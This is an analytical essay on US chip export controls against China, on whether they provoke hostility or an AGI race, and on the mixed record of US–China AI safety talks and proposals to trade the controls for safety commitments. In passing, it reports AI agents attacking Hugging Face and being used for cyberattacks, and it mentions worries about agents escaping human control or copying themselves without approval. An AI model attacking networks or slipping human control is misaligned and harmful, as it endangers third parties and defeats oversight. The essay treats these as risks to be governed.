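Beijing may have turned away from the H20 only out of caution about an unreliable supplier, but critics of the controls see a more hostile reaction. They argue that the controls, and the way Americans justify them, convince Chinese leaders that Washington intends to stay dominant permanently, and that Beijing responds by racing harder in AI and retaliating. If they are right, the controls increase enmity, in the Oxford race model's sense, which would cancel some or all of the safety that a longer lead provides.

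The charge depends as much on what supporters of the controls say as on the rules themselves. Sullivan and Amodei have both called for as large a lead as possible, and Amodei hoped for a unipolar world in his 2025 essay. If the goal has no upper limit, a rival cannot expect any size of lead to satisfy Washington.

### How Chinese officials describe the controls

Two months after the October 2022 rule, China filed a complaint against it at the World Trade Organization. Its commerce ministry has since described one American rule after another as a misuse of national security to hold back Chinese industry. In May 2025, the US Commerce Department said in guidance that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world would probably breach American export rules. The ministry replied that Washington was trying to contain China and denying other countries the right to develop advanced chips and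 AI, according to the Hungarian newspaper Népszava (*Kína szerint egyoldalú megfélemlítés a kínai félvezetők betiltására tett amerikai kísérlet*). The ministry also warned that anyone who helped enforce the American measure might be breaking Chinese law.

A ministry spokeswoman made much the same complaint in June 2026, days after BIS confirmed that its licence rule covered Chinese subsidiaries abroad (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026). When BIS issued the remote-access rule in November, the foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun called it economic coercion that went against what the two governments had agreed (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the same day if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*,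 2026).

These officials talk about industry and development and hardly discuss BIS's stated reason for its rules, which is to keep advanced chips from China's armed forces. Sullivan's 2022 speech made it easy to see the rules as aimed at China's economy, because it grouped clean energy with computing.

Public protests are weak evidence of what leaders privately believe, though, because governments protest against most restrictions, and the ministry uses similar words for measures unrelated to chips. On 1 December its list of grievances included the remote-access rule, Treasury sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups, and more than 20 actions by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms (Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*). However, Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told Bloomberg that the controls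 upset Beijing more than practically anything else at the moment, "other than maybe Taiwan" (The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026)).

### Beijing's reply to Amodei

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Amodei asked AI developers to slow down and asked Washington to stop sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Several Chinese officials and newspapers gave differing replies, but headlines soon reported that Beijing had called his appeal a Cold War script.

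The Cold War charge came from Global Times, a nationalist tabloid that belongs to the Communist Party's People's Daily. Its 13 September editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" (NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*). Stan (2026) uses the word "script" in the headline *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The foreign ministry was milder. Asked about the essay on 14 September, Guo said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026).

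Reports disagree about what the commerce ministry was responding to. Stan writes that it called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". The Korea Times reports that the ministry was answering an advisory, issued the week before by the FBI, the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency, that accused Chinese developers of malicious distillation. The ministry called that claim groundless and accused Washington of seeking a monopoly. The Korea Times account seems more likely to be right. Stan remarks on how strange it was for a ministry to treat a chief executive's blog post as White House policy, but a reply to the US government would not be strange. The ministry may also have responded to both the essay and the advisory.

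| Speaker | Date in September 2026 | Main charge | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Times editorial | 13 | The essay is a "Cold War playbook" | Amodei's essay |
| Chen Yixin, minister of state security | 13 | "Certain nations" use their AI advantage to hinder others' innovation | His own essay on AI and national security |
| Guo Jiakun, foreign ministry | 14 | Fearmongering disrupts AI governance | A question about Amodei's essay |
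| Commerce ministry | Reported on 14 | The US wants a monopoly, or hegemony, in AI | Probably the distillation advisory |
| China Daily commentary | Mid-September | The call was a coordinated response to Chinese competition | The essay, and support for it from Altman and Musk |

According to ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026), a report in a Paraguayan newspaper, the Global Times editorial accused Amodei of wanting to "strangle" Chinese development first, to widen the gap, and then negotiate a slowdown with Beijing. Except for the word "strangle", this is close to what Amodei proposed. The editorial treated his safety argument as a cover for this plan. It also treated his request that AI companies protect their model weights from theft as part of an effort to contain China, although safety advocates want the weights protected from any thief.

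Xiang Ligang, a telecoms analyst, saw a contradiction in the requests, telling Global Times that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to slow China down. Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics in Shenzhen, said that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". The critics fear that when Americans talk this way, they give Beijing a reason to treat its own developers as strategic infrastructure too.

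Dropping the request for a chip ban would have removed only some of these objections. People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a reprint of a Global Times news report, attributed the proposal to Anthropic's fear of competitors. China Daily, a state-run English-language paper, said the American companies also wanted to win favourable policy at home and excite investors (Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*).

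The hacking abilities of American AI models would worry a Chinese security minister and cause hostility even without chip controls. Chen wrote in his essay that some countries and organisations could now find software vulnerabilities at scale and carry out complex hacking, which put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk, and he referred to the technology of Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Which American measures Beijing has retaliated against

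China dominates the supply of several minerals needed to make chips, magnets and weapons. It produced 99 percent of the world's low-purity gallium in 2025, according to US Geological Survey estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Beijing can therefore answer American limits on advanced products with limits on raw materials.

| Date | Chinese move | What it answered |
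|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Requires licences to export gallium and germanium to any country | Officially, national security; it came days after new Dutch limits on chipmaking equipment |
| 3 December 2024 | Bans exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US, and of all dual-use goods to its military | American controls on chips and equipment from the day before |
| 4 February 2025 | Restricts tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, indium and some molybdenum products | Tariffs |
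| April 2025 | Controls exports of seven rare earths | Tariffs |
| October 2025 | Widens the rare-earth controls | Probably a wider American blacklist, during a tariff dispute |
| November 2025 | Suspends the October controls and most of the December 2024 ban for a year | The truce that Trump and Xi reached in Busan |
| August 2026 | Tightens exports of drone parts and penalises several American companies | Measures by the FCC and the Department of Homeland Security |
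| 24 November 2026 | Extends the suspension of the minerals ban to 27 January 2027 | Keeps the truce going, eight days after the remote-access rule |

Of the six hostile moves, only the December 2024 ban was clearly a response to chip controls, though the July 2023 licences probably were too. Carnegie Endowment's *Rocks vs. Chips* (2025) describes the December ban as the commerce ministry's first outright ban on exporting such minerals to the United States. The ministry also tried to stop third countries from passing the minerals on to American buyers, much as BIS uses the foreign direct product rule to control exports of chips made in Taiwan.

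The rare-earth controls hurt far more, because manufacturers need these metals for magnets in cars, drones and missiles. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the analyst Paul Triolo counts them as retaliation for American technology controls. But VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) links the April 2025 controls to Trump's worldwide tariffs. The timing supports VOA's account, since Beijing announced the controls within days of the tariffs.

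China's October 2025 rare earth controls are harder to classify. At the end of September, BIS had extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. That rule was an export control, but it covered far more than chips, and the two governments were also fighting over tariffs. NDTV reports that Xi used rare earths both to make Trump back down from triple-digit tariffs and to block a rule that would have put many more Chinese companies under American sanctions.

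Part of this record still supports critics of the chip controls. Beijing tested its outright minerals ban in a dispute over chips, then used similar tools against tariffs with much greater effect. However, the Carnegie Endowment traces China's efforts to gain leverage from minerals back several decades, so Beijing would probably have had such tools ready for a trade war anyway.

Beijing's response to the remote-access rule does not fit well with the charge that the controls fuel rivalry. The Business Times describes a tacit bargain behind the truce, in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept critical minerals flowing. The November rule seemed to break that bargain. Beijing could have retaliated by letting its suspension of the 2024 ban expire as scheduled on 27 November.

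Instead, Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen on 18 November, a welcome he had given no other foreign leader since taking office (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*). The Chinese summary of their talks did not mention chips. Six days later the commerce ministry extended the suspension, and by early December Beijing had apparently taken no countermeasure against the rule itself.

Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says Beijing blames the new curbs on divisions within the Trump administration and considers Trump its best hope of stopping more (NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*). Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that the ban on sales to American military users stayed in force, and that the two-month extension roughly matched the end of the tariff truce. Beijing did not carry out its threat but kept the option to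 do so.

That threat also restrains Washington. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters that the United States "has to tread carefully" now that China can cut off rare earths, and that American data centres also depend on Chinese components. Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China's economy, expects in *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) that fear of retaliation will help keep Washington from committing fully to strict controls. Since the truce, each government's power to hurt the other has done more to limit the dispute than to escalate it, but the two sides renew the truce a few weeks at a time, so it could end quickly.

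### Whether China was racing to general AI

Triolo also argues that the controls began as a safety idea, which was to limit access to compute so that no one could misuse advanced AI. He writes that advocates narrowed that aim to China around 2021 and 2022. American officials and companies also came to believe that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead too great for any rival to challenge.

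Triolo argues that this belief is dangerous because neither government can tell how close the other is to AGI. A government that thought it was about to lose might attack the other's data centres, by hacking or with weapons. He thinks Beijing might move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips, if it believed American companies were close to AGI. He calls the arms race a "self-fulfilling prophecy" and points out that in 2017 Amodei himself warned that a race between the two countries could cause safety catastrophes.

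Others have challenged the evidence for the race. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI (quoted in Rendall et al.). The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission had very little evidence that China was pursuing AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued more broadly in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the claim of a Chinese sprint to AGI lacks good support and that repeating it could start a real one.

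The critics seem to be right about the Chinese state. Rendall and colleagues agree with them, and Chinese regulators held up new models for months in 2023, which also supports their view. Stronger evidence is that Beijing discouraged its companies from buying the H200, the best chip on offer. A government that expected the first country with AGI to dominate the world would be unlikely to do that. Beijing accepted slower AI progress in exchange for independence from American suppliers.

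The claim is weaker for AI in general and for Chinese companies. In a 2017 national plan, the Chinese government set a goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and DeepSeek has said that its goal is AGI since it was founded in 2023. China was competing hard in AI before American officials talked of a race, but its government doesn't appear to have organised that effort around reaching AGI first.

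This evidence is also a problem for the critics. If the controls had provoked a race to AGI, it should be visible after four years, yet Beijing was turning down chips in 2026. The controls seem to have made China want its own chips sooner, which is a different and slower response than a race to AGI. Triolo could answer that the danger lies ahead. He wrote in 2025 that officials in Beijing knew about the American idea of a decisive advantage but had probably not thought it through, and they may take it more seriously as AI improves.

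The controls are also separate from the talk of a race. BIS justified its first rule in 2022 mainly by military uses of chips, two years before the commission called for an AGI project. An administration could drop either the controls or the talk of winning AI without dropping the other. The critics' best evidence is about the talk, so it supports changing the language more strongly than lifting the controls.

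Rhodium Group's forecasts give a sense of the harm that could follow if the controls do push Beijing to build chips faster. They compare all the AI compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, a broader measure than the sixteenfold gap between leading developers.

| American policy | Advantage in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Advantage in 2030 if it grows fast |
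|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement, with H200 licences withdrawn | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Chinese companies rent compute through American cloud providers | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

If China's production would grow at the same speed under either policy, strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead. But if strict enforcement turns slow growth into fast growth, the US advantage in 2030 is 5 to 1 under both policies. The United States would then have accepted a more hostile relationship for a lead that was larger in 2027 but not in 2030.

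### Other explanations for the hostility

Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing would compete just as hard without them. China's chip fund and AI plans do date from before 2022, but that doesn't show how much the controls intensified the competition.

Supporters also point out that Beijing kept steering companies towards Chinese chips after Washington relaxed the controls. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong told Bloomberg after the November rule that China's priority was to wean itself off the United States within two to three years, and that its timeline had "accelerated but hasn't changed". If easing the rules does not slow that effort, the rules may not be driving it.

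The relaxation was a poor test, however. BIS kept the equipment controls and could have stopped H200 sales again at any time. According to CNA, Trump suggested in November that China might get Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. An offer of old chips would confirm the suspicions of a Chinese official who already believes that Washington wants a permanent lead. Trust can also take much longer to recover than to lose, so the controls may have caused the distrust even though Beijing didn't respond to the relaxation.

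The two countries have other reasons to be hostile, above all Taiwan and trade. Beijing claimed Taiwan decades before anyone trained a large AI model. Most of China's retaliation since 2025 has been in response to tariffs or measures such as the FCC's. In August 2026 China's commerce ministry called its countermeasures "generally restrained" and promised more if Washington added restrictions, without limiting the warning to chips (Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026)).

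Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society says the American and Chinese governments each want "to make sure the other side cannot establish a tech chokepoint over them". On her account, American chip controls and Chinese rare-earth controls come from the same fear, and each new control gives the other government more reason to be afraid. If she is right, the chip controls are both a result of the rivalry and one of its causes, which makes it hard to say how much hostility would remain without them.

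### What evidence would isolate the controls' effect

The United States imposed no new tariff on China in the same week as the chip rules of December 2024 or November 2026. Beijing retaliated within a day against the first rule and, so far as is known, took no action against the second. By 2026 it had a truce to protect and a stronger means of retaliation in reserve, and it hoped to win over the US president. Beijing's response to a chip rule apparently depends on the rest of the relationship, so no single episode can show how much hostility the controls create.

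Comparing industries would give better evidence. If Chinese spending on self-sufficiency rose sharply in chips after each American rule but grew steadily in industries the United States does not restrict, the controls would be the likely cause of the sharp increases. Party documents from before and after each rule could show whether officials changed their plans or only their public explanations. The clearest signs of a race to AGI would be Beijing letting its leading developers import every foreign chip they could get, or pooling the country's compute for one of them.

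January 2027 may provide another test. The tariff truce expires on the 10th and the pause on the minerals ban on the 27th. If the two governments renew the truce but Beijing lets the ban return, the most plausible reason would be the remote-access rule or the chip bills in Congress. If both agreements lapse together, it will be hard to separate the effect of the chip controls from that of the tariff dispute. Washington made a joint lapse more likely on 25 November, when it announced a plan for a new 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods.

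## Whether the controls prevent or encourage cooperation on shared risks

Some AI dangers threaten both the United States and China, such as a model that helps terrorists make a pathogen or a swarm of agents that attacks networks in both countries. Critics say the chip controls destroy the trust needed for joint work on these dangers and leave Beijing with no reason to talk.

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic claimed almost the opposite. It supports AI safety talks with Chinese experts and thinks they are most likely to succeed when the United States "maintains a large capabilities advantage", because a lead gives America more influence over AI safety in China and elsewhere. It also expects a lead to help democracies get favourable terms from authoritarian states.

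If the critics are right, US–China contacts should largely stop after Washington tightens the controls, while Anthropic's claim implies that they should achieve more when the American lead is larger.

### The record since 2022

| Change in the chip rules | Nearest high-level contact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022: first rule | 14 November 2022: Biden and Xi meet in Bali | Nothing on AI, but they agree to resume climate talks |
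| October 2023: BIS closes the gap that let Nvidia sell the A800 and H800 | 15 November 2023: Biden and Xi meet in California | Agreement to hold government talks on AI |
| 7 May 2024: Washington revokes some licences for chip sales to Huawei | 14 May 2024: AI talks in Geneva | Exchange of views, with no joint statement |
| 2 December 2024: new limits on equipment and memory | 16 November 2024: Biden and Xi meet in Lima | Agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
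| January 2026: case-by-case licences for the H200 | May 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Beijing | Agreement to start an AI dialogue |
| 31 May 2026: BIS confirms that its rules cover Chinese subsidiaries abroad | September 2026: talks in New York, then a summit in Washington | AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents |
| 16 November 2026: remote-access rule | 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | A spoken understanding on military AI and a promise of "joint guardrails" |

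The record so far counts against the prediction that the controls prevent cooperation. In 2022 and 2023 Biden and Xi met about a month after a major new chip rule, and the second meeting produced the agreement that led to the AI talks in Geneva. Beijing does break off talks to punish Washington, but it has done so over Taiwan. It suspended climate and some military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited the island, and it halted nuclear arms-control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales there. It has not yet broken off a dialogue on AI because of a chip rule.

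The critics have a better case about how much these talks achieved. In Geneva the Chinese delegation protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry, and the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI. Tarun Chhabra, now at Anthropic, was one of the leaders of the American delegation. The Biden administration and Beijing never held a second round. According to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*, little cooperation followed the Lima understanding on nuclear weapons until May 2026. But those eighteen months included a change of president and a trade war, and the United States first tightened and then loosened the controls.

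Washington loosened the controls before the two governments reached their next agreement after Lima, which fits the critics' view. China's foreign ministry confirmed in May 2026 that the two leaders had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Global Times, *Chinese, US leaders agree to launch intergovernmental AI dialogue*). But Stan (2026) notes in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that by September the two governments had signed nothing and the licensed chips were still not moving.

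The record doesn't support Anthropic's prediction either. The Geneva talks and the Lima understanding came before DeepSeek's R1, when the American lead was 18 months by Anthropic's own estimate. The two governments set up their only standing channel on AI when the lead was about half a year. Anthropic could answer that Beijing will make real concessions only when it expects the American lead to last, but nobody has been able to test that yet.

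A lead in AI can also make the country that holds it less willing to talk. After the September summit, Trump put the American lead at a year or more, well above most estimates, and gave it as his reason for keeping China at a distance. "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot," he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He saw the lead as something to protect from negotiation, whereas Anthropic wants to use a lead to negotiate from strength.

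The timing of the 2026 agreements fits a shared fear of AI misuse better than it fits the theory that the controls prevent cooperation or the theory that they encourage it. In April, Anthropic's Mythos model had shown how well AI could find security holes. After the May summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries wanted a protocol to keep such models away from non-state actors. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Nikkei report that the Americans planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents at the September talks.

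### What the September agreement covers

At talks in New York on 20 September, Bessent proposed that the US and China notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* reports that Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said export controls weren't on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI. Stanciuc describes these controls as the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. Washington thus offered nothing on chips in return for the notification channel, and Beijing agreed to it within a week.

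The two governments published nearly identical accounts of the dialogue, though Washington calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). Both said the two sides would exchange views on risks and benefits and meet again in November or earlier. Neither account commits developers to anything. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent had suggested topics including agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. It also reports that Beijing wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, which the Trump administration opposes.

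By mid-November the channel was still mostly unimplemented. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on November 10 that officials had talked "at a technical level" but that there was nothing to announce (Prokerala's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026)). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public explanation of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Without a clear threshold for alerts, each government can decide for itself whether an embarrassing incident is serious enough to report.

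### What the leaders decided in Shenzhen

The remote-access rule and the Nvidia scandal were the hardest test of the critics' claim. Before the summit, the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote that the scandal had ended already faint hopes for cooperation on AI safety. *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* (MacCarthy, 2026) quotes her view as the conventional wisdom and disagrees with it. MacCarthy thinks Beijing has already given up on American chips and would rather accept a temporary gap in quality than permanent dependence. If he is right, another restriction would take away little that Beijing still hoped to get, so it has no reason to abandon talks that serve its own interests.

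AI safety remained on the US–China agenda, as MacCarthy had predicted. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). On 19 November, the day the rule took effect, Xi told Trump that the two countries should communicate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always stays under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

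The decisions lacked detail. Trump announced the next day that he and Xi had agreed to "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would contain or when officials would negotiate them. Bessent then told CNBC that both presidents had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting includes that understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

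The understanding is broader than the one from Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is weaker in form, because Biden's and Xi's governments both put the Lima understanding in writing. Trump also told the other leaders at the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Guardrails agreed by two governments might not count as globalist regulation, but developers couldn't rely on that distinction when making plans.

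Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely since the Nvidia scandal. She said Beijing sees an internal fight in Washington and does not know whom it can talk to. If she is right, uncertainty about American policy is hurting cooperation more than the restrictions are.

The controls may give Beijing a reason to keep talking. In the Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, Alicia Garcia Herrero argues that Beijing must negotiate with the friendlier members of Trump's team to head off further rules. But if Beijing is talking to prevent the next chip rule, it only needs to keep the talks going. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar quoted in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), thinks keeping them going was Xi's goal in all three of the year's summits. The number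 of meetings is therefore weak evidence of how much either side will give up for safety.

### Talks between scientists

Scientists have kept in contact while government talks have started and stopped. The best-known series of meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brings together researchers such as Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China. It first met in England in October 2023, the month BIS extended its chip ban, and has since met in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on proposed "red lines" for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Amodei's proposed waiting period, which came two and a half years later, concerns a similar subject.

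Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, has helped lead unofficial talks on military AI with the Brookings Institution. In Paris in February 2025, she said that US–China relations were moving in the wrong direction just as the science was advancing quickly, and that this was harming joint work on the risks. She was speaking about the relationship as a whole, so her complaint supports critics of the chip controls only to the extent that the controls are responsible for its decline. She is also close enough to the Chinese government to have reason to blame Washington.

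Official and unofficial views have also begun to converge. In late 2026, a committee of the World Internet Conference published a report that assesses frontier risks in terms familiar to Western safety researchers. MacCarthy, who describes the conference as an international group affiliated with China's internet regulator, takes the report as a sign that Beijing is ready to move beyond policing content and address cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The controls evidently did not stop this change, but nothing suggests they caused it.

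Participants in scientific dialogues can agree on which dangers matter and how to test for them, but they cannot bind a company or open a data centre to inspectors. The controls probably do more harm to cooperation on binding rules and inspections, because these require each government to trust the other with sensitive facts.

### What so few cases can show

Seven pairs of events are too few to separate the effect of the controls from other influences, and the pairs are not independent. Summits like Bali and Shenzhen take place on dates set long in advance, so two presidents may meet soon after a chip rule only because both were already due to attend. Washington also times its rules around the meetings. CNA reports that Trump had put off tougher chip limits, and that on the day Commerce issued the remote-access rule he told reporters, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you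 get there." If Washington holds back the measures most likely to wreck a summit, chip controls will look more harmless in the record than they are.

The record also leaves out agreements the two governments never tried to reach. Without the controls, the Geneva talks might have led to a second round and the incident channel might have existed two years earlier, or Beijing might have seen less reason to talk to Washington about AI at all. The evidence rules out only the strong version of the critics' claim, that controls end contact. It also gives no clear support to Anthropic's claim, because the one period with a long lead produced a single day of talks and one sentence about nuclear weapons.

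### A simulation of the October 2022 rule

One way to get more cases is to simulate them. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models predict the effects of AI policies, using the October 2022 chip rule as its running example. It covers 1,233 laws, rules and other policy documents. For each policy, the system chooses the affected parties from a list of 34 roles, such as chipmakers and governments, and gives each a character based on its public record, including votes, lobbying reports and company filings.

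In the interactive version, a language model plays each party. Each agent has some private information, including how the rule affects it. Over several rounds, each agent chooses which others to approach and proposes joint action, stating what it offers, what it needs in return and why acting together would be better than acting alone. The researchers compare the resulting coalitions with commitments the real parties made.

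In the case study of the chip rule, agents playing governments and firms formed coalitions that included both the United States and China only when the rules of the simulation required a coalition to contain a rival. This suggests that the agents could agree on a joint proposal with a rival but would not seek out a rival on their own. Supporters of formal talks could take some encouragement from this, because a summit agenda also obliges governments to deal with their rivals.

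It is weak evidence about real governments, for several reasons:

- The agents build their characters from past behaviour. An agent based on a record of American restrictions and Chinese retaliation will tend to continue them.
- The comparison with real commitments favours coalitions that already exist. The United States and China made no joint commitment around the 2022 rule, so a simulation that produced one would have looked wrong.
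- The researchers train on policies from before 2024 and test on later ones, which puts the 2022 rule on the training side. The underlying models may also have read about what happened afterwards.
- Letting the agents talk did not make the predictions more accurate than the best alternative. A smaller model that the researchers had trained on the policy records did better at predicting whom a policy would help or harm.

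Le and colleagues also cite research finding that role-playing language models agree with each other too readily and represent real groups poorly. Excess agreement should make coalitions more common, so the absence of a US–China coalition is slightly more meaningful. But the agents were reacting to a rule that one country had imposed on the other. In 2026 the real governments, facing a shared danger, set up an incident channel while the controls were still in force.

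### Using the controls to bargain

Washington has so far kept chip controls separate from AI safety in its dealings with Beijing. It could instead offer to ease the controls in return for Chinese commitments on safety. The possible offers differ in how much Beijing wants them and how easily Washington could withdraw them.

| Possible offer | Value to Beijing | Whether Washington could take it back |
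|---|---|---|
| H200-class chips | Low; Beijing has discouraged purchases, and Bessent speaks of a "paucity" of orders | It could stop shipments but not recover delivered chips |
| Blackwell chips | Probably higher, since they are more than twice as fast | Same as above; a bill in Congress would ban sales for at least 18 months |
| Remote access | High for companies, which may get a fifth of China's compute this way | Yes, at any time, because the chips stay abroad |
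| Chipmaking equipment | Probably the highest, because it would help China do without foreign chips | It could stop repairs but not remove installed machines |

Beijing would most value offers that Washington could not undo. Washington could cut off remote access overnight, so it would leave Chinese companies with the dependence that Beijing wants to escape. This makes a single deal hard to balance. Trump's suggestion that China might have only "older chips" would give Beijing little reason to make concessions. When asked on 23 November whether Beijing was negotiating to buy them, the foreign ministry only referred to its earlier objections to the controls (Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*).

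In return for chips, Washington could ask Chinese developers to test models before release and share the results, to report serious incidents, or to limit the size of their training runs. Beijing has already agreed in principle to something like the first two without getting any chips, so Washington would gain little by trading chips for them unless it got much stronger versions, such as tests by outside inspectors. Limits on training would be a bigger concession, and an offer of chips might help to secure them. But China is unlikely to accept a limit that does not also apply to American companies, and Trump has said that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes".

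Even a generous offer may fail because Beijing doesn't believe it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that access to American chips is worth 100 units to Beijing and that limits on training would cost it 40. If it has to accept the limits first, the deal is worthwhile only if it thinks there is more than a 40 percent chance that Washington will keep its word:

chance of a kept promise × value of the chips > cost of the limits

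If Huawei's progress cuts the value of American chips to 50, the chance that Washington keeps its promise has to exceed 80 percent. Once the value falls below 40, even a promise certain to be kept isn't enough. China's progress in making its own chips therefore makes the bargain harder to reach, even if Washington becomes more trustworthy.

Washington's reversals over the H20 and H200 chips would not give Beijing much confidence that the United States would keep a promise. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, told Bloomberg that American agencies have "different practices" and that Beijing is being patient while the United States "tries to decide what they want to do" (Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*). Congress could also block what a president had promised, and the next president could reverse it.

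The official reason for the controls also makes them harder to trade for safety measures. BIS restricts chips mainly because of China's military, and a Chinese developer does not address that concern by testing its chatbots for biological risks. To promise to lift the controls in return for safety measures, Washington would have to decide that the military risk was acceptable after all. China hawks would object, with some reason, that the controls were never imposed on those terms.

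Smaller steps would make such an agreement easier to trust. If the two governments divided the deal into ten equal stages, with chips released after each one, Beijing would risk about 4 units at a time instead of 40, and each kept promise would make the next more believable. This works reasonably well for licences and rented compute, but chipmaking machines that let China build its own chips are harder to divide into stages.

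### Whether chips are a good bargaining tool at all

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are becoming a weaker point of control because smugglers evade the rules and developers can improve models with better algorithms instead of more hardware. Chatham House also expects countries to gain more from using AI widely, often with smaller models, than from building the largest ones. It says Washington's policy changes leave allies such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan unable to plan. It recommends that allies coordinate additional controls on who can use powerful models, at what scale and for which requests.

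The argument about algorithms is the weakest of these, since American developers can use the same algorithms with far more compute. The argument about time is stronger. If each year of Chinese chip production makes American chips less valuable to Beijing, a government that hopes to trade the controls for a safety agreement should do so soon.

Amodei counters that controls "preserve optionality", because Washington can lift a ban later but can't take back chips it has already let China buy. He is right that those sales can't be undone, but an offer to lift the controls becomes less valuable as China learns to do without American supply, and the controls help push it to do so. Waiting makes sense for someone who expects a crisis within a few years to make both governments more willing to deal. If China can make enough good chips before such a crisis comes, the offer will have lost its value.

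### Making the controls conditional

Washington could use the controls for safety without relying on trading them away later. It would first propose a joint framework and say openly that it will keep or tighten the controls only if Beijing refuses to join. Washington has never made China this offer, but it made a weaker form of it to other countries under the Diffusion Rule, which gave data centres that met security conditions better access to chips.

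The design would work in four steps.

1. Washington publishes the obligations it proposes for both countries, such as tests before release, incident reports and a register of very large training runs.
2. It says which controls it would ease for a China that joined and which it would keep in any case, such as the ban on sales to the armed forces.
3. It leaves the existing controls in place while Beijing considers the offer, and sets a deadline.
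4. If Beijing refuses or later breaks the terms, Washington keeps or tightens the controls, gives the refusal as its reason and states what would reverse the decision.

Unconditional controls are simpler to run and cause no delay, but Beijing can do nothing to end them. Conditional controls might also make it easier for allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits if Beijing publicly rejected a reasonable safety agreement.

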